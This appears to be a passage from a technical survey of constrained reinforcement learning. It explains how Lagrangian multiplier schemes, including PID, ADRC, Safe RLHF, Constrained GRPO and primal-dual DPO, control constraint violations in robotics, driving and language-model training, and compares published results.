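A single training run may still not produce a feasible policy. On Ant with a limit of 400, the gradient rule's average cost was 323 with a standard deviation of 163. If the costs are roughly normally distributed, about a third of such runs exceed the limit. A designer who needs a feasible policy therefore has to measure the cost of each trained agent and discard those that exceed the limit, whichever method produced them. Spoor and colleagues also raise the possibility of training with a stricter limit than the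 real one, which would make each run more likely to meet the real limit.

A sweep over fixed coefficients is more useful than a learned multiplier when a team hasn't yet set a limit, such as how many collisions to accept. The team can compare the 25 resulting policies and choose among them, whereas a learned multiplier would need a new training run for each limit the team wanted to consider.

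## Why limits are broken during training

A training run that ends within its cost limit may have broken the limit hundreds of times along the way. Three problems contribute to this, and they have different remedies: the multiplier can respond to a cost only after the agent has incurred it, the algorithm has to estimate the cost from a small number of episodes, and the policy takes time to change.

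### Delay and overshoot

Suppose the cost limit is 25, λ starts at 1 with a step size of 0.035, and four successive batches of episodes have average costs of 45, 35, 25 and 15. The first batch is 20 units over the limit, so λ rises by 0.035 × 20 = 0.70, to 1.70. The second batch raises it to 2.05, the third leaves it unchanged, and the fourth lowers it to 1.70.

The multiplier λ peaks just as the cost falls to the limit. It is as high after a cost of 15 as it was after a cost of 45, so training keeps pushing the cost down after this is no longer necessary. The agent becomes too cautious, and λ slowly falls. By the time the cost climbs past the limit again, λ may be too low to stop it.

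Engineers call this kind of rule integral control, because the response depends on the sum of past errors. Stooke and colleagues saw oscillation, a typical problem with integral control, when they trained a simulated four-legged robot to press buttons while avoiding obstacles. The cost and the multiplier rose and fell throughout training, a quarter of a cycle apart. They found that an ordinary multiplier led to oscillations or slow-settling overshoot in most Safety Gym tasks.

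A larger step size shortens the delay. When the same robot had to walk to a series of goals with a cost limit of 50, larger steps made the oscillations shorter and smaller until they disappeared, but very large steps also reduced the return. The likely reason appears in the button task, where λ jumped between extremes at a step size of 0.1, so some policy updates gave almost no weight to the cost and others almost none to the reward.

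### PID control of the multiplier

Stooke and colleagues kept the integral term and added two more, which gives proportional-integral-derivative (PID) control:

λ = max(0, K_P Δ + K_I I + K_D ∂).

Δ is the current excess, J_C − d. I is the running sum of these excesses, and the algorithm keeps this sum at zero or above. ∂ is the increase in cost since an earlier measurement, or zero if the cost has fallen. The designer chooses the three coefficients, called gains. With K_P = K_D = 0, the rule is the ordinary multiplier update.

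The proportional term depends on the current excess and falls to zero as soon as the cost is back at the limit. The table shows the example above with this term added, using K_P = 0.05.

| Average cost | λ with the integral term only | λ with the proportional term added |
|---|---|---|
| 45 | 1.70 | 2.70 |
| 35 | 2.05 | 2.55 |
| 25 | 2.05 | 2.05 |
| 15 | 1.70 | 1.20 |

The penalty is now highest when the cost is highest. The proportional term cannot replace the integral term, because it is zero when the cost is at the limit. If the task needs λ = 2 and K_P is 0.05, a purely proportional rule reaches that value only when the cost is 40 units over the limit.

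The derivative term can respond before any violation. If the cost rises from 5 to 15 and K_D is 0.05, the term adds 0.5 to λ while the cost is still below the limit of 25. Because the term is never negative, it does not weaken the penalty while the cost is falling.

Proportional control works like friction. In the one-state example, where p and λ circled the solution, small continuous updates follow the equation

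p″ + βp′ + α(p − 0.3) = 0,

where α is the strength of the integral term and β that of the proportional term. With β = 0, this is a spring without friction. With steps of 0.1 and a proportional gain of 0.5, the distance from the solution shrinks by about 2% per update, whereas before it grew by 0.5%.

Stooke and colleagues tested the method on four Safety Gym tasks, with four runs for each setting. They measured total violation by adding up every policy's excess over the limit, counting policies under the limit as zero. In all four tasks, the proportional term lowered total violation for a wide range of integral gains below 0.1. On the walking task, it also achieved combinations of high return and low total violation that the ordinary update did not reach at any step size they tried. The derivative term removed the overshoot that remained on the button task. When they raised the limit on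 a simpler task from 10 to 35 partway through training, the derivative term made the cost rise more gradually towards the new limit.

The proportional and derivative terms also respond to noise in the measured cost. Stooke and colleagues therefore smoothed the proportional term with a moving average that gave each new measurement a weight of 5%, and calculated the derivative from costs 15 updates apart. This smoothing brings back some of the delay. The team also chose the gains by hand. *Saute RL* (2022) had less success with PID control, and found no significant difference from an ordinary multiplier even after considerable tuning.

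### Estimating and cancelling disturbances

Active disturbance rejection control (ADRC) is an engineering method that continually estimates disturbances to a system and tries to cancel them. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies it to the multiplier, λ. The paper models the cost as a moving object, where λ slows its rise and an unknown force f represents everything else that affects it, including policy changes and sampling noise. The model gives λ a plus sign, but the paper's final rule follows only if the sign is minus, as it should be for a penalty.

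The controller compares the cost with a moving target r(t) instead of the limit d. The target starts at the agent's initial cost and moves smoothly to d. If the initial cost is 65 and not yet changing, the limit is 25 and the target's speed setting is 0.1, the target is about 54 after 10 updates, 41 after 20 and 27 after 50. This design allows early violations in order to avoid the overreaction that would cause later ones. If the agent starts below the limit, the target is at first stricter than the limit.

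If e is the difference between the cost and the target, the rule is

λ = (a + ωb)e + (b + ω)e′ + ωa∫e − r″,

where a and b are gains and ω determines how quickly the estimate of f adapts. With a constant target and a fixed ω, this is an ordinary PID rule. The new parts are therefore the moving target and a procedure that sets ω from the observed costs. That procedure divides by the change between successive measurements, so it could become erratic when two measurements are nearly equal.

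The table gives the percentage of violations during training on two tasks. In CarPush a small car pushes a box, and in RacecarGoal a racing car drives to a series of goals. DDPG and TD3 are off-policy algorithms, which also learn from data that earlier policies collected.

| Algorithm | CarPush: ordinary, PID, ADRC | RacecarGoal: ordinary, PID, ADRC |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 68, 62, 42 | 81, 72, 47 |
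| TRPO | 55, 45, 29 | 64, 49, 34 |
| DDPG | 66, 52, 47 | 71, 72, 68 |
| TD3 | 81, 70, 41 | 75, 73, 71 |

ADRC had the lowest violation rate in every row, but its lowest was still 29%. Mingxu Zhang and colleagues report reductions of up to 74% across their experiments. In these two tasks, ADRC reduced the rate by 4% to 50% relative to an ordinary multiplier.

Both new parts helped. In a separate test of PPO on RacecarGoal, the full method had a violation rate of 33%, compared with 79% for PID. The rate was 65% without the moving target and 54% without the observer gain ω. It still depended heavily on the gains. Lowering a from 1 to 0.01 cut the rate from 70% to 20%, and changing the target's speed moved it between 33% and 63%. The paper's theorems guarantee a smaller estimation error and a shorter delay than integral control, but they apply to the simplified model of the cost and do not limit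 violations by a neural-network policy.

### Slow starts

A multiplier λ that starts at zero has no effect until the violations have added up. Suppose the agent's cost stays at 50, the limit is 25, the integral gain is 0.001 and the update uses raw costs. λ then rises by 0.025 per update and takes 40 updates to reach 1. With the batches of 13,312 steps that Stooke and colleagues used, that is about 530 episodes of 1,000 steps at twice the permitted cost. They point out that the convergence proofs require the multiplier to change more slowly than the policy, which encourages this delay.

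Starting with a larger λ helps if the agent is dangerous from the beginning. But often it becomes dangerous only when it gets better at the task, like the four-legged robot in the CPO experiments, which broke its limit when it learned to run. If that robot's early cost is 5, the limit is 25 and the step size is 0.035, a λ that starts at 1 falls to 0.3 after one update and to zero after the next. To last a hundred such updates, λ would have to start at 70, which might prevent the robot from learning to run.

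When Belouadah and colleagues varied the multiplier's starting value in PPO-Lagrangian, large values often led to overly cautious policies, while small ones could cause long violations or oscillations. *Constrained Proximal Policy Optimization* (2023) attributes opposite results on two running tasks to slow, unstable multiplier updates. With the ordinary multiplier, a simple robot became too cautious, while a four-legged one took a long time to bring its cost down to the limit.

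A proportional term partly solves the problem because it responds fully to the first measured violation, but it cannot prevent the violations in the batch where that violation was measured.

### Final cost and training cost in Safety Gym

Ray and colleagues built Safety Gym partly to measure the harm that agents do while learning. Its three robots must reach goals, press buttons or push a box while avoiding forbidden areas, fragile vases, pillars, moving objects and the wrong buttons. By default, each step with an unsafe contact incurs a cost of 1. The layout changes in every episode, so an agent cannot memorise a safe route.

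The researchers trained five algorithms on all 18 constrained tasks with three random seeds each. In the table, a value of 1 means the same result as unconstrained PPO. The last column is the total cost during training divided by the number of steps.

| Algorithm | Final return | Final excess over the limit | Cost rate over training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| TRPO | 1.09 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
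| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.27 |
| CPO | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.65 |

The Lagrangian methods finished close to the limit, but with only a quarter to a third of PPO's return. CPO kept most of PPO's return, but its excess over the limit was still 59% of PPO's, although CPO was meant to stay close to the limit at every update. Ray and colleagues were surprised by how poorly it compared with the simpler Lagrangian methods.

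A Lagrangian agent's final excess was 97% or 98% lower than PPO's, while its cost rate over training was only about 75% lower. Early violations explain only part of this difference, because the cost rate also includes permitted costs. If PPO incurs 100 units per episode and the limit is 25, an agent that incurs exactly 25 in every episode never exceeds the limit but still has a normalised cost rate of 0.25. Ray and colleagues prefer to count every cost because each unsafe contact does the same harm whether or not the episode exceeds the limit. Measuring how often or how far an agent exceeded its limit also requires the excess at each update.

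### Errors in the estimated cost

Rare accidents make the measured cost unreliable. Suppose an accident costs 500 and happens in 5% of episodes, so the expected cost per episode equals the limit of 25. In a batch of 20 episodes, there is a 36% chance of no accidents, a 38% chance of one and a 26% chance of two or more. With a step size of 0.035, λ falls by up to 0.88 in the first case, stays the same in the second and rises by at least 0.88 in the third. λ therefore changes between batches even if the policy stays the same. After a few batches without accidents, λ may be low enough for the policy to become more dangerous.

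Larger batches reduce this noise but require more episodes between updates. Averaging over past batches requires no extra episodes, but the average includes data from outdated policies. PID control makes the problem worse unless the designer smooths the measurements. With K_P = 0.05, one extra accident in a batch adds 1.25 to λ through the proportional term alone.

A biased cost critic causes a different error. PPO-Lagrangian updates λ from measured episode costs, but it uses the critic's estimates to determine which actions to discourage. Suppose an action is more dangerous than average, but the critic wrongly gives it a cost advantage of −0.5. The combined advantage, A_R − λA_C, then includes a bonus of 0.5 at λ = 1. If the agent breaks its limit and λ rises to 3, the bonus grows to 1.5, so the higher penalty encourages the action that caused the violation. Training has to correct the critic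 before a higher λ can help.

Off-policy algorithms are especially prone to this problem because they choose actions using the critic's predictions and also train the critic partly on them. Suppose two actions both cost 10, and the critic's error for each is independently +4 or −4 with equal probability. The lower of the two predictions is 8 on average, so an agent that looks for low costs will tend to choose actions whose cost the critic underestimates. TD3 guards against the corresponding error in rewards by training two critics and using the lower prediction, whereas for costs the cautious choice would be the higher one.

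The off-policy results of Mingxu Zhang and colleagues are consistent with such errors but do not establish them. On RacecarGoal, ADRC reduced violations greatly with PPO and TRPO but by only three or four percentage points with DDPG and TD3. If delay in the multiplier had been the main problem with DDPG and TD3, better control should have helped them more. But ADRC halved TD3's violation rate on CarPush, and the researchers did not compare the critics' predictions with actual costs.

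CPO also makes errors because it treats the cost as a linear function of the policy's parameters. Suppose changing a parameter by x gives a true cost of 20 + 2x + x². The linear approximation is 20 + 2x, so with a limit of 25 the algorithm may choose x = 2.5, which has a true cost of 31.25. CPO often chooses an update whose predicted cost is exactly at the limit, and any underestimate then causes a violation.

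*Constrained Proximal Policy Optimization* reports that CPO exceeded the limit in all four of its test tasks and attributes this to approximation errors. Its own method met the limit, using a recovery update that brings the policy back after a violation. *Lyapunov Barrier Policy Optimization* (2021) reports that, on a small constructed example, its method was less sensitive than CPO to errors in the learned value estimates.

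### How long violations last and how large they get

Belouadah and colleagues measured recovery as well as final performance. Their algorithm, CSPO, adjusts its squared penalty on the excess to the steepness of the cost. If g is the excess and ∇g its gradient with respect to the policy's parameters, the smallest change that brings a linear approximation of the cost back to the limit has length

g / |∇g|.

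With an excess of 10, the policy has to move 2 units if the cost changes by 5 per unit, but 20 units if it changes by 0.5. CSPO therefore raises the effective multiplier to

λ + αg/|∇g|²

while the agent is above the limit. The setting α is the fraction of the excess that the correction aims to remove. Like a proportional term, the correction disappears at the limit, but it is stronger where the cost is flat and weaker where it is steep.

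The experiments compared CSPO with eleven other methods on nine simulated tasks with a cost limit of 25. They used five random seeds, and each run lasted 10 million steps, divided into 500 epochs. For six of the methods, the results include the number of violations and the average number of epochs before the cost returned to the limit. The violation counts appear to refer to epochs over the limit, because some are too high for that many separate violations of the reported average length to fit in 500 epochs.

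| Task | PPO-Lagrangian: violations, epochs to recover | CSPO: violations, epochs to recover |
|---|---|---|
| PointGoal | 112, 7.1 | 66, 3.1 |
| PointButton | 83, 5.1 | 104, 3.7 |
| CarGoal | 141, 7.2 | 117, 4.2 |
| CarButton | 214, 11.8 | 116, 4.5 |
| Ant | 122, 14.0 | 123, 5.2 |
| Humanoid | 140, 9.7 | 101, 4.9 |
| HalfCheetah | 110, 26.3 | 40, 8.2 |
| Hopper | 83, 20.7 | 13, 2.3 |
| Swimmer | 28, 8.7 | 20, 4.4 |

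CSPO recovered faster than PPO-Lagrangian on every task and had fewer violations on seven of the nine. On Ant the two methods had about the same number, so CSPO seems to have replaced long violations with shorter, more frequent ones. APPO, an earlier method that also combines a multiplier with a squared penalty, recovered faster than CSPO on Ant, Humanoid and HalfCheetah. Some of CSPO's advantage may therefore come from having any immediate penalty on the excess, not from the adjustment for steepness.

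A policy's average cost at the end of training reveals little about how often the limit was broken along the way. On Ant, PPO-Lagrangian finished with an average cost of 24.3, within the limit, after spending 122 epochs above it. Belouadah and colleagues also excluded the first 30% of training when they calculated the frequency of violations. Multipliers that are slow to rise lead to most of their violations in that early period, and the multipliers of both methods started at just 0.001 in these experiments.

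CSPO still depends on a good estimate of the cost gradient, which is noisy when costs are rare or abrupt. It limits and smooths the correction to prevent extreme values, and uses an α of 0.3 for navigation and 0.85 for locomotion. An automatic rule that increased α with the size of the violation controlled the cost about as well but did not consistently improve the return.

Single episodes can have costs far above the average, which none of these counts measures. In *Saute RL*'s test with a car driving to goals, training episodes under PID control had an average cost of 13.7, but the 90th percentile was 48 and the 99th was 83. The ordinary multiplier had a higher average, 16.7, but a lower 99th percentile, about 64. *Saute RL*'s own method, which adds cost information to the agent's state, had an average of 0.2 and a cost of zero at both percentiles.

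OmniSafe's *Case Study* plots the costs of all episodes during training, using five seeds and 10 million steps per run. PPO-Lagrangian optimized for high rewards, but its costs had large extremes and many episodes exceeded the limit. PID control markedly reduced the extremes, and P3O had fewer oscillations but slightly lower rewards. However, the plots leave out points more than three standard deviations from the mean. In the accident example above, the mean is 25 and the standard deviation is 109, so this filter would remove every accident and leave only episodes with zero cost.

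### Limits that no policy can meet

If the lowest cost any policy can reach is 30 and the limit is 25, every policy exceeds the limit by at least 5. With a step size of 0.035, λ then grows by at least 0.175 per update and passes 88 after 500 updates. If the algorithm divides the objective by 1 + λ, the reward by then has only about 1% of the weight. Without that division, training can collapse, as it did in the game-character study.

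A multiplier that has grown large can also cause trouble after the limit becomes attainable. Suppose the designer fixes a faulty sensor after those 500 updates and the cost falls to 20. Then λ decreases by 0.175 per update and takes another 500 updates to return to its starting value. The agent stays needlessly cautious for most of that time. A cap on λ shortens this recovery, but if the cap is too low, the agent will break a limit it could have met.

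*Balancing Constraints and Rewards with Meta-Gradient D4PG* (2020) treats the limit as soft and looks for a better trade-off between return and violations. One method, MetaL, combines RCPO with D4PG, an off-policy algorithm for continuous control, and learns the multiplier's learning rate during training. It adjusts the rate using a meta-gradient, which estimates how a small change in the rate would have altered the outcome of an update. No learning rate can make an impossible limit attainable, but a lower one could slow the growth of λ and keep some weight on the reward. A second method, MeSh, uses meta-gradients to make the reward-shaping function more flexible. The paper reports that MetaL achieved a better trade-off than the baselines.

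The multiplier can rise even when the limit is attainable, because the agent is learning slowly or its critic is biased. Training a second agent only to minimise the cost can show that the limit is attainable, but this agent may also miss an attainable limit if it gets stuck in a poor local minimum.

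## Constrained training of language and driving models

Developers often fine-tune language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of responses to the same prompt, and a network called the reward model learns to predict which response they prefer. Reinforcement learning then trains the language model to write responses that the reward model scores highly. The prompt is the state, the response is the action, and the episode ends after one response. PPO implementations treat each token (a word or part of a word) as a separate action, but the score arrives only with the last token.

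A robot can measure its torque, but no instrument measures how harmful a response is. Constrained RLHF therefore trains a second scoring network, the cost model, and limits its average score:

E[C(x, y)] ≤ d,

where x is a prompt from the training set, y is the language model's response and C(x, y) is the response's score.

A model can meet this limit and still give harmful responses, because the limit applies to the average score. In the most common design, harmful responses score above zero and harmless ones below, so very safe responses can offset harmful ones. If 90 responses score −2 and 10 score +15, the average is −0.3, which meets a limit of zero even though one response in ten is harmful. Torque and collision costs are never negative, so a limit of zero on them rules out every violation.

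The average also depends on the prompts. Suppose a model averages +2 on dangerous questions and −4 on questions about cooking. Its overall average is −1 if half the prompts are about cooking and +0.8 if a fifth are, so the same model can pass on one set of prompts and fail on another. The scores are also predictions from the cost model, which can be wrong.

### Safe RLHF

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) introduced a design that much later work on constrained RLHF builds on. *BeaverTails* (2023), a paper about a dataset of human preferences, had already applied an early version of it.

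Their annotators ranked each pair of responses twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. If a user asks how to become a serial killer, a detailed answer is more helpful but a refusal is less harmful. With a single ranking, each annotator would have to decide which matters more. Annotators agreed with each other 69% of the time on helpfulness and 67% on harmlessness when the rankings were separate, compared with 62% for a single ranking. They also labelled each response as safe if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories, and as harmful otherwise.

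The cost model learns from both the rankings and the labels. Training fits its score, C, so that the probability of a "harmful" label is 1/(1 + e^−C). A score of zero therefore means a 50% chance of that label, −3 means about 5%, and +3 means about 95%.

Dai and colleagues first wrote the constraint as C ≤ 0 for every possible response, but they found this hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning, so they limited the average of C instead. The limit was 0 in the first of three rounds of training and −3 in the other two. If every response had C = −3, about 5% would be harmful. But the average is also −3 if 80% of responses have C = −6 and 20% have C = +9, in which case about 20% are harmful.

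They trained the policy with PPO-Lagrangian, using the rule

ln λ ← ln λ + αλ(E[C] − d)

for the multiplier, where α is the learning rate and a moving average of recent scores estimates E[C]. The logarithm keeps λ positive, but it also makes a small λ slow to respond. With α = 0.04 and an excess of 2, one update raises λ from 1 to about 1.083, but from 0.1 to only 0.1008. If λ has shrunk during a long safe period, it will therefore take many updates to respond to a new violation.

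Like most RLHF methods, Dai and colleagues' method penalises the language model for moving away from its starting point, as measured by the KL divergence. They add half of this penalty to the reward and half to the cost, so its weight stays the same for any λ when the algorithm divides the combined objective by 1 + λ.

The starting model was Alpaca-7B, an instruction-following model with seven billion parameters. In each round, the researchers collected new responses and labels, trained new reward and cost models, and fine-tuned the language model again. From the second round on, they also added prompts that had provoked harmful responses. Annotators judged 53.08% of Alpaca-7B's responses to the evaluation prompts harmful, compared with 2.45% after the third round. Human ratings rose by 364 Elo points for helpfulness and 238 for harmlessness. On the usual Elo scale, this means people would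 prefer the final model to Alpaca-7B about 89% of the time for helpfulness and 80% for harmlessness.

These judgements came from people, so they are better evidence than the cost model's scores. The cost model classified 96% of test responses correctly in the first round, but only 85% and 86% in the next two. However, the fall from 53% to 2% reflects the whole procedure, including the new prompts and labels, so it doesn't show how much the learned multiplier contributed.

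### Fixed weights and later criticism

To isolate the multiplier's effect, Dai and colleagues trained models with the reward r − νc for seven fixed values of the weight ν. They used GPT-4 to compare these models with Alpaca-7B. Weights of 0.01 and 0.5 favoured helpfulness too much, while weights of 5, 10 and 100 favoured harmlessness too much. Weights of 1 and 2 improved both, but by less than Safe RLHF did.

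In theory, a fixed weight should work better here than in the one-state example. With a KL penalty of weight β, the best policy for a given λ is

π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) exp((r(x, y) − λc(x, y))/β),

where π_ref is the starting model. This policy is unique, so there are no ties between safe and unsafe policies, and a fixed weight equal to the optimal multiplier has the constrained optimum as its solution. Safe RLHF's advantage over weights of 1 and 2 therefore probably came from reaching a better weight, from changing the weight during training, or from chance. Seven runs with widely spaced weights can't distinguish between these explanations.

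*Safe RLHF-V* (2025) uses the same multiplier update for models that take both images and text. *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization* (2024) describes Safe RLHF as more complex and less stable than standard RLHF, because it needs two scoring models and must adjust the policy and the multiplier together.

Several papers change the constraint or how it is enforced. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points out that Safe RLHF doesn't formally guarantee how likely the trained model is to meet its limit, and aims to provide such a guarantee. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) counts a response as safe only if its own cost is zero or below, so a very safe response can't compensate for a harmful one. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) returns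 to a fixed penalty. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) trades off reward against cost while the language model generates its response, without changing the model's weights.

### Limits on the reward models

A learned score can also stop being useful when training optimises it too far. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2023) used one reward model in place of human judgement and trained a second to imitate it. Optimising too far against the second model can lower the score from the first. The same can happen with a cost model, so a falling average cost doesn't prove that responses are becoming safer.

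In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) used multipliers to keep each reward from rising past the point where it stops being useful. They trained GPT-2, a small language model, to continue everyday conversations. One reward measured how closely the wording matched a human reply, and the other measured whether the reply had the same intent, such as asking a question. In place of human ratings, they used an average of other automatic measures of quality and diversity.

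Training on either reward alone first raised the evaluation score and then lowered it. The turning point is called the proxy point. Because the two rewards are correlated, the best combination of reward values differed from the two individual proxy points, so a designer can't find each value separately.

Their method adjusts a multiplier for each reward so that the reward reaches its proxy point without exceeding it. If the constraint is an equality, its multiplier can be negative, which pushes down a reward that has gone too high. To find the proxy points, the researchers either fitted a surface to the results of several runs or searched for them during a single run. Both approaches need regular access to the evaluation measure. The researchers report better evaluation scores, but the test used one small model, one dataset and no human ratings.

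*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) re-implemented the method with a reward model based on a large language model and found that a large multiplier takes a long time to fall after its constraint is satisfied. This happens because the original method passes each multiplier through a tanh function to keep it between −1 and 1. When the multiplier is 0.95, the slope of tanh is only about a tenth of its slope at zero. The paper replaced tanh with clipping.

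### One denominator for several signals

Safe RLHF needs critics, and for a large model a critic can be another network of the same size. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) avoids this by sampling several responses to the same prompt and comparing them with each other. If a response's reward is R_i, its advantage is

A_i = (R_i − mean(R)) / std(R),

where the mean and standard deviation are over the group. Training makes responses above the group's average more likely.

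With constraints, a programmer can either combine the reward and costs into one score and then normalise it, or normalise each signal before combining them. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2026) shows that the order matters. The method uses the normalised multipliers from the game-character study, so raising one weight lowers the others. Combining the signals before normalising them adds another interaction.

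If S = λ_R R − Σ λ_k C_k is the combined score, each normalised cost enters the advantage with weight

λ_k std(C_k) / std(S),

and the reward's weight has the same form. Since std(S) depends on all the multipliers, changing one of them changes every weight. The table gives an example with three uncorrelated signals. The coefficients don't have to add up to 1 here, so the denominator causes all the changes in the other two weights.

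| | Reward | Lava cost | Battery cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation in the group | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Weight when all coefficients are 1 | 0.87 | 0.44 | 0.22 |
| Weight when the lava coefficient is 4 | 0.44 | 0.89 | 0.11 |

Quadrupling the lava coefficient only doubles the weight of lava, and it halves the weights of the reward and the battery.

Girgis and colleagues say that this also changes the importance of the reward relative to the other constraints. Within one group, the reward's weight is four times the battery's in both rows. But an update adds up many groups, each with its own denominator, so their relative importance can still change. If battery use varies mostly in groups where lava contact also varies, and the reward varies mostly in other groups, raising the lava coefficient weakens the battery constraint relative to the reward.

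The effect is greatest when a signal doesn't vary within a group. Suppose the reward has a coefficient of 0.01 and the lava signal has one of 0.99, but no episode in the group touches lava. The combined score then varies only through 0.01R. Dividing by its standard deviation cancels the 0.01, so the reward counts in full and the multiplier has almost no influence on that group.

Constrained GRPO, the method of Girgis and colleagues, normalises each signal first:

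A_i = λ_R Z_{R,i} − Σ λ_k Z_{k,i},

where Z is a signal minus its group mean, divided by its own standard deviation. The reward now has a weight of 0.01 in every group in which it varies, and the denominators no longer depend on the multipliers.

### Rare violations in a group of 16

Normalising first also introduces a distortion. For example, a group might have 16 responses, each with a cost of 1 if it violates the constraint and 0 otherwise.

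| Violations | Standard deviation | Normalised cost of a violation | Normalised cost of a safe response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | – | No signal |
| 1 | 0.24 | 3.87 | −0.26 |
| 8 | 0.50 | 1 | −1 |
| 16 | 0 | No signal | – |

In the original Lagrangian, a violation always scores λ lower than a safe response. After normalisation, the difference is 4.13λ if the group contains one violation and 2λ if it contains eight, so a lone violation is penalised about twice as much. The penalty also depends on the group size, since the difference for a lone violation in a group of 64 would be about 8λ.

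Extra weight on rare violations may be useful, but most groups contain none to learn from. If each response has a 1% chance of a violation, about 85% of groups of 16 responses have none. Rare violations still affect the multiplier, because its update uses the raw violation rate over the whole batch.

Normalising the reward also discards the size of any benefit from breaking the rule. Suppose the one violating response earns 0.1 more than the other fifteen, which all earn the same. Its normalised reward is 3.87, the same as its normalised cost, and would still be 3.87 if it earned 10 more. Whether training encourages the violation depends only on whether λ_R exceeds λ_k, whereas with the original Lagrangian it would depend on how the gain compares with the penalty.

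Girgis and colleagues concede that their method does not exactly preserve the original Lagrangian. The multiplier still rises until the violation rate is within the limit, so the method can find a feasible policy. But that policy may use its permitted violations on prompts where breaking the rule gains little, so it might not be the best feasible policy.

### Results on a grid, on roads and in arithmetic

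The first test used a 10 × 10 grid in which an agent had to reach a goal while avoiding lava and keeping its battery charged, with a limit of 1% on each kind of violation. Over five random seeds, normalising before combining made training more stable, and the violation rates rose towards the permitted 1%. Combining before normalising drove both rates almost to zero, even though the multipliers were small.

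In a separate sweep of fixed weights, a lava weight of just 0.01 almost eliminated lava contact when the signals were combined first. The shared denominator can explain this. The agent earns 1 for reaching the goal and nothing otherwise, so if all eight episodes in a group succeed, the reward doesn't vary and even a tiny lava penalty gets full weight.

For the driving test, Girgis and colleagues fine-tuned a three-billion-parameter model that takes camera images as input and outputs a four-second trajectory. They set a 99% target for each of three requirements: causing no collision, staying on the drivable area and driving in the right direction. The reward combined progress, comfort and similar measures. The table shows results on difficult test scenes. The first three columns are percentages for 450 real scenes, and the overall scores range from 0 to 1. In the synthetic scenes, the car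 starts in a poor position that it has to correct.

| Method | No at-fault collision | Drivable area | Direction | Score, real scenes | Score, synthetic scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 95.3 | 78.9 | 97.8 | 0.651 | 0.444 |
| GRPO, best fixed weights | 93.2 | 76.5 | 97.1 | 0.623 | 0.385 |
| GRPO trained on the overall score | 89.7 | 80.0 | 94.7 | 0.612 | 0.381 |
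| PPO-Lagrangian | 98.6 | 89.1 | 99.4 | 0.737 | 0.536 |
| Multipliers, combining first | 95.5 | 88.7 | 98.7 | 0.743 | 0.436 |
| Multipliers, normalising first | 95.7 | 92.8 | 98.9 | 0.774 | 0.516 |

Normalising first gave the best score on real scenes but missed all three targets. The car caused a collision in 4.3% of these scenes, more than four times the intended rate, and left the drivable area in 7.2%. PPO-Lagrangian caused fewer collisions and scored higher on the synthetic scenes, but it made less progress along the route and needed a critic. These scores have no error bars. With 450 scenes, a collision rate near 4% has a sampling error of about one percentage point, so the difference in collisions between the two Constrained GRPO variants could be due to chance.

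The training curves support the explanation about denominators more directly. When the signals were combined before being normalised, the drivable-area multiplier rose almost to its maximum, but compliance stayed below 99% and the car's progress kept increasing. One would expect this if the reward regained full strength in every group whose trajectories all stayed on the road or all left it. When the signals were normalised first, drivable-area compliance improved within about 1,000 steps and progress fell.

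The overall score is zero whenever the car breaks one of the main rules. If this happens in all 16 trajectories in a group, they all score zero and GRPO learns nothing from them. This may be why training directly on the overall score worked poorly. The fixed weights also did worse than no reinforcement learning, but the researchers tried only two sets of weights, each with both orders of normalisation.

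In the third test, language models of three sizes solved school mathematics problems. The reward favoured short answers, while the constraints required correct answers, the right format and whole-number results. Girgis and colleagues report that the constrained models met all their constraints on the training problems. The table compares the target for correct answers with the results on test problems. GDPO, another GRPO variant, normalises each signal but has no learned multipliers.

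| Model size | Target | PPO-Lagrangian | GDPO | Combining first | Normalising first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 75% | 60.4% | 62.9% | 64.0% | 71.2% |
| 3 billion | 90% | 64.2% | 77.0% | 75.1% | 80.2% |
| 7 billion | 95% | 89.1% | 76.8% | 73.1% | 88.7% |

Normalising first did best at the two smaller model sizes. At the largest, it did about as well as PPO-Lagrangian and gave shorter answers (257 tokens compared with 328). But it missed its target at every size, by 4 to 10 percentage points. Girgis and colleagues call this a small shift in performance. If the target were a safety limit, the 3-billion-parameter model would have broken the rule on about 20% of new problems when the designer had allowed 10%.

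### Primal-dual preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on ranked pairs of responses without a separate reward model. It relies on the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, which one can reverse to calculate the reward from the policy:

r(x, y) = β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + a term that depends only on the prompt.

The last term cancels when comparing two responses to the same prompt, so training can adjust π directly until the implied rewards match people's rankings.

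A constrained version would need pairs ranked by r − λc, but annotators rank helpfulness and harmfulness separately. Du, Kong and Srikant (2025), in *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment*, solve this in two steps. They first train a model π_r on the helpfulness rankings with ordinary DPO. Rearranging the formula then gives the cost in terms of two policies:

c(x, y) = (β/λ) log(π_r(y|x)/π(y|x)) + a term that depends only on the prompt.

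The second step trains π until these implied costs match the harmfulness rankings. With β = 1 and λ = 2, if one response has a cost 1 unit higher than another, π's odds of choosing it over the other should equal π_r's odds divided by e², or about 7.4. The method trains two models, whereas Safe RLHF trains a reward model, a cost model and the final language model.

In the full algorithm, people label samples from each new policy as safe or unsafe, and λ rises or falls with the estimated cost. Du and colleagues prove that the shortfall in reward and the excess cost both shrink in proportion to 1/√K after K rounds, apart from errors due to limited data. At that rate, ten times the accuracy requires 100 times as many rounds, each of which involves training a language model. The proof assumes Slater's condition, a known bound on the multiplier, and preferences that follow the same logistic formula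 as in Safe RLHF.

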